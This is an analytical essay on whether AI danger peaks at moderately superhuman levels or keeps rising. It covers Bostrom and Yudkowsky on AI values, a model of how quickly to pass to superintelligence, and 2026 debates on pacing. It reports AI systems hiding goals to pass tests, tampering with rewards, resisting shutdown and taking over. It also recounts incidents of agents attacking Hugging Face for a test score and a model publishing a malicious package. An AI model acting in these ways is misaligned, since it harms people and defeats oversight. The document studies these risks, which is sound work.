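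A system with bad goals would also have a reason to keep them as it became more intelligent. Bostrom points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. An AI that wanted only to count sand might avoid studying moral philosophy if it expected that doing so would change what it wanted.

One of the exceptions he lists suggests that a system's values might even be better in the intermediate range. An agent that needs partners might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because they would otherwise refuse to deal with it. A moderately superhuman system may need people's trust, but a superintelligence without equals would not.

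### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky once held the view that Bostrom rejects. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he writes that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would automatically do the right thing, and would understand what was right better than people could. In August 1999 he was still telling den Otter that altruism was "the default state of intelligence", although he put the chance of benevolence at only 50%.

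Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what seemed a minor problem. Some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to have no meaning. Until then he had thought that nobody had a good reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence, since any superintelligence would do the right thing. But people who wanted this protection had a reason to support a different project. Yudkowsky thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning.

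So he started working out how to write a fallback morality into an AI, in case pure logic gave it no motives. He now thinks the work mattered more than his reasons for starting it, because it made him consider in detail how a program could come to have any morality.

He says his original error came from treating "right" as meaning "supported by an argument that would persuade any mind". Someone who separates the two ideas can still believe in moral truths, but has no reason to expect every superintelligence to act on them.

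In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky says that he finally gave up the old view while writing a science-fiction story involving a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. The effect had no mind, yet it narrowed the range of possible futures, as human intelligence and natural selection do. He began to think of all three as "optimization processes". An AI of this kind uses a model of the world to predict what each action will lead to and a utility function to score the results. With a different function, the same machinery would "steer the future anywhere".

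He then realized that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. As far as he could make sense of the design, it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with nothing to use it for.

A reader called Roko objected in the comments that a mind need not work like this, and said he had seen no evidence that minds that rewrite themselves tend to become utility maximisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not utility maximisers. His main point still holds, because a mind without a fixed utility function isn't necessarily good. But if Roko is right, a mind's goals could change as it learns, which the argument for better values requires.

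In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for AI that learns to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then values it. Yudkowsky feared that such an AI might fill the world with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by the pictures.

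Hibbard is probably right that a more intelligent system would know the difference between a picture and a happy person. But it could still make pictures if training had given it a goal that pictures satisfy. Greater intelligence would help only if the system also used its new knowledge to correct the goal.

### Whether coherent values are good values

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines the values of existing language models by testing whether their stated preferences fit a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number so that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. If they fit, a model that would rather save a forest than a museum, and a museum than a library, should also choose the forest over the library. Choices involving gambles provide a stricter test. If saving the forest is worth 10, saving the museum 6 and saving nothing 0, then a 50% chance of saving the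 forest should be worth 5, and the model should prefer to save the museum for certain.

The researchers found that more capable models appear to have more coherent preferences, but coherent preferences aren't necessarily good ones. An AI that wants only paperclips is perfectly coherent, because it can rank any two outcomes by counting paperclips, while a kind person who keeps changing her mind is less coherent. If a system's goals are bad, coherence makes it more dangerous, because people lose the protection that erratic behaviour can give them.

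The finding also warrants caution because a model may not act on the preferences it states. Mythos 5, for instance, published its malicious package after reasoning that it shouldn't.

Roko's comments on Yudkowsky's essay suggest another difficulty. If a utility function can score whole histories of the world, any behaviour will fit some function, even that of a program that switches pointlessly between two states forever. So fitting a function to a model's choices is informative only if the function is fairly simple or predicts choices the researchers hadn't already used to fit it.

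Hägele and colleagues found that their larger models were less consistent on the hardest questions. They measured whether a model gives the same answer each time, whereas *Utility Engineering* tests whether its answers to different questions fit together. A model could improve at one and get worse at the other, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

If preferences become more coherent with ability, people have less reason to hope that superintelligence will correct bad values. The researchers conclude that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it as it becomes more autonomous. A moderately superhuman system could then have settled bad values and a strong reason to pass them on.

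### A superintelligence with nothing to fear

A moderately superhuman system may attack because it expects people to shut it down. A superintelligence that nobody could shut down would not have this motive, so it might leave people alone.

But a superintelligence's security would also remove its reasons for restraint. The weaker system might lose if it attacked, and it may need people to run the power stations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weaker system would gain 0.3 from ending the threat from people and 0.01 from taking their resources, but would lose 0.4 by attacking. The loss is larger than the gain, so it doesn't attack. A superintelligence might gain only 0.001 from ending the threat and 0.02 from the resources, but might lose just 0.0001 by attacking. It has much less to gain than the weaker system, but it attacks because the gain is larger than the loss.

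Bostrom explains why a superintelligence might gain more from extra resources. An agent with poor technology often can't do much with more land or raw materials, so acquiring them may not be worth the effort. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal. A superintelligence could also gradually settle much of the observable universe by launching a single spacecraft that copies itself. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to build better defences or to calculate how best to run the planet.

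A modest goal doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

People might die even if the AI never decided to attack them. In a discussion with the charity evaluator Karnofsky about the dangers of advanced AI, the programmer Tallinn pointed out that humans have driven many species extinct as a side effect of doing other things (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

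Turchin and Denkenberger describe how an AI that had lost interest in the Earth might still harm people. It might build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun and leave the planet in the dark, or its starships might expose the Earth to radiation. It would also have one lasting reason to care what people did, which is that they could build another AI, so it might leave a guardian behind to stop them. People would then have no advanced AI to help them against engineered diseases or asteroids, and if they tried to break free, the AI might sterilise the planet.

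Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than writers used to believe, since it could have many reasons to keep them alive. They suggest persuading the AI that preserving humanity has at least a small value. That could be enough for an AI that controlled a galaxy, because the Earth would be a negligible part of its resources.

The AI would give up the most by sparing the Earth at the beginning, because it starts out here and the planet has about half the material in the solar system's rocky planets, including rich deposits of elements that are hard to find elsewhere. Suppose the AI would give up at most a millionth of everything it could ever have to preserve humanity. It would spare the Earth if working around people meant losing a billionth of that total, but not if the delay to its expansion meant losing a thousandth. People would benefit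 from the AI's later wealth only if they survived this early period.

The argument from security also assumes that the superintelligence has no equals. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that if several AIs reach that level together, they may fight, and their war could devastate the Earth even if none of them was hostile to people. If one of the AIs cared about humanity, its enemy might threaten to kill everyone with a virus. Bostrom thinks other superintelligences, or even the suspicion that one of them is running the world as a simulation, could change what a superintelligence has reason to do in ways nobody fully understands.

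### Tampering with the reward

Developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that is high when the system does what they want. A system might come to pursue a high number rather than the work itself. If it then became capable enough to change the number directly, it could raise the number to its maximum and might have nothing left to do. Danger would then fall at high levels of intelligence because the most capable systems would all have stopped acting.

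Yudkowsky discussed a version of this in 1999, when den Otter told him that the search for the highest pleasure was the most sensible goal. Yudkowsky replied that a mind that pursues pleasure needs some indicator of how much it has, and that it might devote itself to raising the indicator and wrongly believe itself infinitely happy.

Turchin and Denkenberger compare an AI that tampers with its reward to a drug addict. They mention Eurisko, an early self-improving program that had trouble with a rule that interfered with its own measure of success. They think the chance that an AI has tampered with its reward grows with each round of self-improvement. If the chance were 3% per round, for example, the total chance would be about 26% over 10 rounds and 60% over 30.

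They list other reasons why a very advanced AI might halt. A hardware error could corrupt its goal, or it could introduce a bug when rewriting itself. It might decide that no facts about the world can justify any goal, and so give up its own. It might also conclude that the universe already contains infinite value, in which case nothing it did could change the total.

However, Turchin and Denkenberger consider it dangerous for an AI to halt. By this stage the AI may be running the world, so its failure could stop essential services or leave military drones operating without supervision. They expect risk to decline at late stages because halting is unlikely, so their estimate doesn't support the hope that superintelligent systems will switch themselves off.

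Halting would protect people only if the AI stopped before it took control. Its makers would then see a product that didn't work, and they would repair it or train another. After enough attempts, they would probably have a system that kept going.

An AI that had set its reward to the maximum might not stop either. Turchin and Denkenberger note that it might keep building memory to hold an ever larger number, which could be dangerous for everyone else. Even if the number had a limit, the AI could want to keep it at that limit, which would give it reason to prevent people from repairing the reward or cutting off the power. It could never be completely sure of success, and like the AI with 32 paperclips, it could always use more resources to become a little surer.

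This reply depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Suppose it gets one unit of reward at every step and values each step at 99% of the one before. Its whole future is worth 100 units, and it would lose about 90 of them if it were shut down after ten steps. If it values each step at only half the one before, its future is worth 2 units, and it would lose about 0.002 from the same shutdown. An AI that cared so little about the future might do nothing to defend itself.

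An AI might still do harm while trying to gain control of its reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so for a test score, which also shows that an AI can try to cheat its way to a reward well before it is superintelligent. If tampering with its reward made an AI harmless, it might do so in the intermediate range too, and would not explain why danger should peak there.

### The case that danger keeps rising

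Tallinn quoted Bostrom as saying, "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." The transcript is a paraphrase that both speakers edited, so these may not be Bostrom's exact words. On this view, danger falls and then rises as intelligence increases, rather than peaking in the middle. For example, a self-driving car hits fewer people as it becomes more intelligent, but a misaligned system gets better at achieving its goals. The quotation doesn't specify the turning point, but if it is near the human level, danger would rise throughout the intermediate range and beyond.

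Bostrom's 2012 paper gives a reason for the later rise. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to realise that survival and resources would help it reach its goal. For example, a highly intelligent system whose goal is to count sand may see that it could count more reliably if it controlled the beach and nobody could switch it off, which a less intelligent system might not notice. The more intelligent system would also be harder to supervise and more likely to succeed if it tried to take over.

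Karnofsky wasn't convinced that a more intelligent AI had to be dangerous in this way. He imagined a program like Google Maps, which gives people directions but doesn't drive their car. It could predict the results of any action and report them without having any goals. Tallinn answered that such a program would be safe only until somebody connected it to a simple program that repeatedly queried it for the best next action and carried that action out. Karnofsky agreed that it would be enormously dangerous, but worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world. On both views, a better predictor is more dangerous if somebody misuses it.

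In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that people can learn from failures with weaker systems and correct them, but can't correct their first failure with a superintelligence, because it would leave nobody able to try again. Tallinn made a similar point about any takeoff too fast for people to react to, calling such takeoffs "one-way transitions".

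Suppose a method of training AI has five faults, and each failure lets engineers find and repair one. With systems that people can still stop, engineers could survive five failures and end up with a sound method. With a superintelligence, the first failure would leave them no chance to make repairs. They could avoid this by finding all five faults in weaker systems, but some may not appear there. If the fifth appears only in a system too strong to stop, engineers could repair every fault they had seen and still lose control of it.

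In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) is more optimistic about what people can learn from weaker systems. He accepts that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that had decided to kill everyone, but he doesn't think AI research is likely to produce one. He expects the first AIs that act on their own to be clumsy agents that may know a lot about the world but are bad at making and carrying out plans. For example, an AI that was studying cancer and decided to cause it would need to know how people would react when a computer started recommending tobacco and sunbeds, as well as what causes cancer. Agar thinks people would notice the AI's malevolence and correct it. He compares this to raising a child, except that engineers can rewrite an AI's programming.

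If Agar is right, people will have many chances to correct AI's goals before it becomes powerful, and AIs with good goals will help restrain the others. He worries more about malevolent people who get control of knowledgeable but clumsy AIs.

The events of 2026 partly support Agar. OpenAI's agents were clumsy enough to get caught, but the earliest break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for about three months. Engineers can't correct today's models by rewriting "offending lines of code", as he hoped, because a model's goals come from training and aren't written in any particular line. They can retrain the model, but then they have to judge from its behaviour whether the goal has changed or the model has only learned to hide it.

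Agar's optimism also depends on agents staying clumsy until their makers have corrected their goals. An AI that becomes a competent planner before then might conceal its goals until it can win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Agar and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both hold that people can correct failures at lower levels, but they disagree about whether a system corrected at those levels will still be safe when it is far more capable.

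### What the two camps disagree about

People can disagree about whether danger falls again at much higher levels while agreeing about how much harm a catastrophe would do. A superintelligence that turned against people could kill everyone, while a weaker system might leave survivors. Those who expect superintelligence to be wise or secure can accept this and still think the danger falls, because they think a superintelligence is less likely to turn against people.

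They do disagree about the hazard rate, but a yearly rate is an awkward measure of the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Much of that danger is step risk, the chance that making the transition to superintelligence once causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned and takes over within a week. If it turns out to be safe, the hazard rate falls from a very high level during that week to only 0.1% a year afterwards.

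Turchin and Denkenberger could accept the same forecast, because the peak in danger they expect could come as late as when an AI seizes global power. The two sides would then agree on when the danger was greatest but disagree on whether the AI responsible was moderately superhuman or already a superintelligence.

The disagreement about total risk is more substantial. Suppose again that the total risk is about 8% over a two-year intermediate range and 5% over the first fifty years of superintelligence. The intermediate range is then more dangerous, but adding the 40% step risk raises the total for superintelligence to about 43%.

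So a person who believes that great intelligence makes AI harmless can say without contradiction that the intermediate range carries more total risk. Agar might also put the step risk close to zero, but because he expects people to have corrected AI's goals at lower levels. His argument that superintelligence is safer therefore implies that the intermediate range is fairly safe as well.

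## How fast to cross the range

The longer AI stays in the intermediate range, the more time there is for a catastrophe in that range. But leaving early means moving to superintelligence with less preparation. People who want to survive both stages have to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids are an example, because a planet that can't deflect them is about twice as likely to suffer a large impact in two thousand years as in one thousand. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends once the transition is over. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model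 of AGI deployment risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers the name "transition risk" for step risk.

In the intermediate range, the chance that a terrorist uses AI to make a disease is a state risk, since every extra year gives terrorists more opportunities. The chance that the first superintelligence has the wrong goals is a step risk. Repeated step risks can add up over the years much as a state risk does, for example if companies replace their best model every two months and each replacement has a small chance of going badly wrong.

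### The crossing model

A simple model shows how the two risks trade off. Let *h* be the hazard rate in the intermediate range and *T* the number of years AI stays there. Let *s* be the chance that the step to superintelligence ends in catastrophe if people take it at once. Preparation reduces this chance at a rate *k*, so after *T* years it is *s* × exp(−*kT*), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The chance of surviving the wait is exp(−*hT*). The chance of coming through both is therefore:

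exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *s* × exp(−*kT*))

In this example, *s* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3 a year, so each year of preparation removes about 26% of the remaining step risk. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The table compares a hazard rate of 0.02 (about a 2% chance of catastrophe each year) with one of 0.2 (about 18%).

| Years in the range | Step risk on leaving | Chance of success if *h* is 0.02 | Chance of success if *h* is 0.2 |
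|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 62% | 52% |
| 2 | 27% | 70% | 49% |
| 5 | 11% | 80% | 33% |
| 7 | 6% | 82% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | 80% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 67% | 2% |

At the lower hazard rate, the chance of success is highest, at 0.82, with a stay of about 6.9 years in the range. At the higher rate, the best stay is about 0.74 years, or nine months, and the chance of success is 0.52, hardly better than the 0.50 from crossing at once.

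If people leave the intermediate range at the best time, waiting there carries about the same risk of catastrophe in both cases, 13% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher. But at the lower rate they leave after 6.9 years, when the risk of the step has fallen to about 6%, while at the higher rate they leave after nine months, when it is still 40%. Most of the added risk from a more dangerous intermediate range in this example therefore comes from people leaving before they are ready.

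At the lower hazard rate, the range also contributes more to the total risk than the step, 13% against 5%, even though the step was far more dangerous to begin with. Which is more dangerous in total therefore depends partly on how long people choose to wait.

A short delay at the start is worthwhile if preparation lowers the step risk faster than waiting reduces the existing chance of success. With *s* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.3, preparation lowers the step risk at a rate of 15 percentage points a year (*k* × *s*). If *h* is 0.2, waiting reduces the existing 50% chance of success at a rate of 10 points a year (*h* × (1 − *s*)), so a short wait makes sense.

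In general, waiting helps only if *ks* is greater than *h*(1 − *s*), or equivalently if *s* > *h*/(*h* + *k*). This threshold is 0.4 when *h* is 0.2, and about 0.06 when *h* is 0.02. It is best to leave once preparation has lowered the step risk to this threshold, which takes ln(*s*(*h* + *k*)/*h*)/*k* years.

Faster preparation can make the best wait longer or shorter. With *h* at 0.02 and *k* at only 0.01, the threshold is about 0.67, so people should cross at once. Preparation achieves too little to justify the danger of waiting. If *k* is 0.1, they should wait about 11 years. If *k* is 3, they should wait less than a year and a half, because the work is soon done.

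### What the model leaves out

The rate *k* depends on whether people use the time well. If companies spend most of it making AI more capable, *k* might be 0.15 instead of 0.3. At the lower hazard rate, the best stay then lengthens to 9.6 years and the chance of success falls to 73%. At the higher hazard rate, waiting no longer improves the chance of success.

The hazard rate can also change. Suppose it is 0.02 for two years and then jumps to 0.2 because a dangerous model becomes free to download. People who leave just before the jump have a 70% chance of success, while those who stay the planned 6.9 years have a 34% chance. If the rate is instead 0.2 for the first year and then falls to 0.02 because defences improve, staying 6.9 years gives a 68% chance, much better than leaving after nine months. So a high hazard rate today is a reason to hurry only if it is likely to last.

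Nobody chooses *T* on behalf of humanity, either. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, and that spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company that will accept a 10% chance of disaster holds back when it estimates the risk at 20%, but goes ahead if someone gives it a technique that cuts the risk to 9%.

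Competition shortens the time available even to a cautious company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked an audience of about a hundred how far ahead of its competitors the first company to automate its own AI research would be. About 40% of them worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was three months, and the company would give up about a third of that for safety. In the crossing model, that month of preparation reduces a step risk of 50% to about 49%. A show of hands is weak evidence about what a company would do, but many of these people would know something about its choices.

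Finally, the model treats every route to success as equally good. It ignores the people who die of ordinary causes while others prepare.

### Lives lost while waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day as central to how fast to proceed. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases that cause them and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

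He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest calculation, they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, and so would live another 1,400 years on average. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33%.

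That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date, and the risk of launching falls as safety research advances. The result has almost the same form as the crossing model, except that *h* is now the ordinary death rate, which he sets at 1 in 40, or 0.025 a year. With *s* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.3, his formula gives a best delay of about 6.3 years.

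When the initial risk is low, he finds that people should launch at once, or after a couple of months if safety research is exceptionally fast. The best delay grows with the risk but usually stays below ten years. Longer delays make sense only if the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, people should never launch.

Other assumptions change the timing but not this pattern. If people care less about distant years, the centuries they might gain count for less, so they should wait longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, they should usually launch sooner. Bostrom also allows for people's aversion to risk, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This makes the best delay somewhat longer.

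The speed of safety research matters more. Bostrom expects moderate progress until the first system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, and then a "safety windfall", because researchers can study the system and use it to help them. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", his term for building that system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

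During the pause, people could also test the system. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% risk or an 80% risk. A single pass raises the chance that its risk is 5% from 50% to about 83%. People should then launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. However, a misaligned system that recognises the test and behaves well would pass, making its risk look lower than it is.

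Bostrom's death rate is also too high for short delays. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. With *h* at 0.008, the crossing model's best stay is about ten years instead of six. The true best stay would be somewhat shorter than ten years, because the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.

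The larger objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might live in the future. If ordinary deaths don't count and other threats have a 0.1% chance each year of permanently ending civilisation, *h* is only 0.001, and the best stay is about 17 years. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he planned to analyse the view that counts future people too, but left it out to keep the text short. He advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

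In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The description fits part of the paper, since Bostrom finds many cases in which people should reach the final stage sooner than they otherwise would. But it leaves out the pause Bostrom often recommends at the end, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

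Bostrom observes that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, while healthy young people can wait for a safer one. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would give everybody more time. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely this is.

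### Outracing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's 1999 plan started from different assumptions and called for much more speed, because it aimed to build an AI before nanotechnological weapons arrived. Its target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He didn't claim that these dates were the most likely, but he warned that people couldn't count on delaying until 2020.

In the model's terms, he thought the hazard rate would be high even before AI reached the intermediate range, so he wanted to both reach and leave the range quickly. He gave even odds of a benevolent superintelligence, which corresponds to an *s* of about 0.5.

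He didn't assign a value to *k*, but it was presumably close to zero, since he didn't yet believe that designers could fix a superintelligence's final goals. If *k* is zero, the threshold *h*/(*h* + *k*) is 1, and waiting is never worthwhile. He therefore had little reason to delay, though he still had a reason to choose the first mind carefully.

By the time of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, he expected much more from preparation. His view of *h* was wrong, at least about the timing, because the nanotechnology he feared still hasn't arrived. If people had built a superintelligence by his deadline, they would have given up years of preparation to escape a danger that was much further away than he thought.

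### An extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down at a point when he thinks preparation has become unusually valuable. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, he says, about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment.

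He gives two reasons for urgency. He says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. He also fears a more capable swarm that is as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

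In the crossing model, an extra year raises the chance of success from 50% to 62% at the lower hazard rate and to 52% at the higher one. A second year raises it to 70% at the lower rate but reduces it to 49% at the higher one. But Amodei wants the extra time before AI reaches the critical levels. If slower development also delays the arrival of swarms that could take over the internet, the hazard rate during the extra years is lower than it would be later.

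Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he doesn't want any slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, which limits how long one could last.

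In November, Amodei made the proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that people must slow down enough to get safely through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He also objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful choices can reduce that chance. The crossing model partly allows for this through *k*, but it assumes that improvement depends only on time, whereas a careful company might achieve more in six months than a careless one would in three years.

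One of his suggestions is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to develop future ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project welcomes the idea but thinks it would delay AI progress by much less than a year. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

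Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, because he doesn't expect researchers to work out how to align a superintelligence with high confidence in a year or two, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he concludes that a sufficient delay probably requires an international agreement. He therefore disagrees with Amodei mainly about *k* and about how low *s* has to be before anyone should take the step.

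### What speed and delay depend on

Crossing quickly makes most sense if the intermediate range is very dangerous and an aligned superintelligence could end the danger. Bostrom argues that if the world's death rate changes sharply around this time, it will probably rise. AI could quickly spread the ability to make biological weapons or swarms of drones, while new medicines would need years of trials before they saved many lives. A long pause would prolong exposure to these threats. He adds that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI might advance explosively when the pause ends, leaving people less chance to adapt to weaker systems.

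Delay makes most sense if the step is very dangerous and research can still make it much safer. A failed step may leave nobody to try again, whereas people can survive many of the accidents and attacks that might happen while they wait. They could also use the time to lower *h* by repairing software and improving defences against disease. If future generations count, ordinary deaths are a much smaller part of the harm from waiting than in Bostrom's calculation.

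People who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is could still disagree about how fast to cross the range. Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI literally causes human extinction at 10 to 30%. If *s* is between 10 and 30% and *k* is 0.3, the best stay is between 1.6 and 5.2 years when *h* is 0.02, but zero when *h* is 0.2, because the step risk is then already below the 40% threshold.

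There is little evidence about *h*, and two years without a catastrophe would add only a little more. The chance of getting through those years safely is 67% if the hazard rate is 0.2 a year and 96% if it is 0.02, so doing so would favour the lower rate by only about three to two. A wrong estimate in either direction greatly lowers the chance of success. People who leave after nine months because they think *h* is 0.2, when it is really 0.02, have a 59% chance of success instead of the 82% they would have had with the right estimate. Those who make the opposite mistake and stay 6.9 years have a 23% chance instead of 52%.

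The value of *k* is no easier to measure. Claude agents have already reduced known faults in small models, which suggests that AI could make preparation much faster. But if Bowkis and colleagues are right that automated research could convince everyone and still be wrong, *k* may look high when it is low. People would then leave the range too early, believing the step had become safe.

Bostrom and Amodei both expect research to be most productive when people have very capable systems to study, which is probably also when *h* is highest. If *s* is 0.5, for example, a year of research before the intermediate range with an *h* of 0.01 and a *k* of 0.1 gives a 54% chance of success. A year inside the range with an *h* of 0.1 and a *k* of 0.6 gives 66%, so it is the better choice. If *k* inside the range is only 0.2, the chance is 53%, and it is slightly better to spend the year before entering.

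### How long the passage might last

Most forecasts give dates for particular abilities, so the time AI would take to cross the range has to be estimated from the gap between those dates. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence less than a year later, by early 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. The group's December 2025 model gave a longer gap, with representative dates of May 2031 for AI that writes software almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. This gap of about three years may include time before the intermediate range, because AI could automate programming well before it outperforms the best people at most intellectual work. By November 2026 expectations had shortened again. Mother Jones quotes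 Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", and Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Zvi reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, but warns that some people are now overreacting and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Second Thoughts forecasts that the intermediate range will last years, if not decades, far longer than any of these estimates.

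If the shorter forecasts are right, AI will cross the range in about nine months, which is also the best crossing time in the crossing model at the higher hazard rate. At the lower rate, people would need to slow the crossing so that it takes several times as long.

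## Stopping at a moderately superhuman level

People could try to stop in the intermediate range instead of crossing it. They might build a guardian, a system somewhat smarter than people that keeps anyone from building something much smarter. Or they might agree on a limit and enforce it themselves.

### A guardian made of people

In September 2000, Alex Future Bokov asked Yudkowsky on the transadmin email list whether protecting the world from nanotechnological disaster would take a superintelligence. Bokov thought an "Earthweb" might be enough. The name comes from a novel by Marc Stiegler in which people across the world pool their ideas online and bet on which are right. An Earthweb consists of people, so its priorities are less likely to conflict with humanity's, and it would need very little new technology.

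Yudkowsky (2000), in *Earthweb from transadmin*, classed an ideal Earthweb as transhuman but not superintelligent. Every idea in it has to fit inside one human mind, which limits how far the Earthweb can grow. But it can build on thousands of successive flashes of genius to reach conclusions that no individual could.

Yudkowsky doubted that a lack of intelligence was the problem. Transhumanists had thought of defences against runaway nanomachines in the 1980s, but nobody had the power to implement them. A guardian has to devise a plan, invent the technology for it, and make sure people use that technology as planned. He expected an Earthweb to fail at the last step because it is public and spread across the world. For example, if it published a design for machines that destroy hostile nanomachines, anyone could turn that design into a weapon. A superintelligence could build the machines itself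 and use them according to a single set of motives.

Yudkowsky also feared that an Earthweb would share the prejudices of whoever had the most money to bet. Betting corrects this gradually, as people who judge well win money and gain influence over later questions. If people with a blind prejudice against AI held 90% of the money, and everyone staked a tenth of their money on each question, the prejudiced would have to lose six times in a row before better-informed people held most of it. But people may get only one chance to find out whether a superintelligence is friendly, and if it isn't, nobody will survive to collect their winnings. Yudkowsky suggested breaking such a question into smaller claims and betting on each.

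People could retire an Earthweb just by leaving it. Because participation would be voluntary, it also couldn't stop a determined laboratory. Giving it a police force would solve that problem, but then somebody would have to control the police.

### Goertzel's steward and nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel considered having an AI do the enforcing. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) uses "Transcension" for any fundamental change that technology makes to life and mind. Goertzel saw two strong options for making such a change go well, which he nicknamed "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". AI Buddha would improve itself without limit, guided by the values of joy, growth and choice. AI Big Brother would rule people, keep the peace and prevent anyone from creating dangerous technology. Goertzel tentatively preferred AI Buddha but thought it riskier. He proposed experimenting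 on less intelligent AIs first, and building AI Big Brother only if self-improving AI turned out to be too frightening.

He also gave Big Brother a kinder name, the "Singularity Steward". It would search worldwide surveillance data for people who were plotting against the established order or might develop forbidden technology. It might even scan everyone's brain as they thought. In extreme cases, Goertzel wrote, it might feel compelled to alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers.

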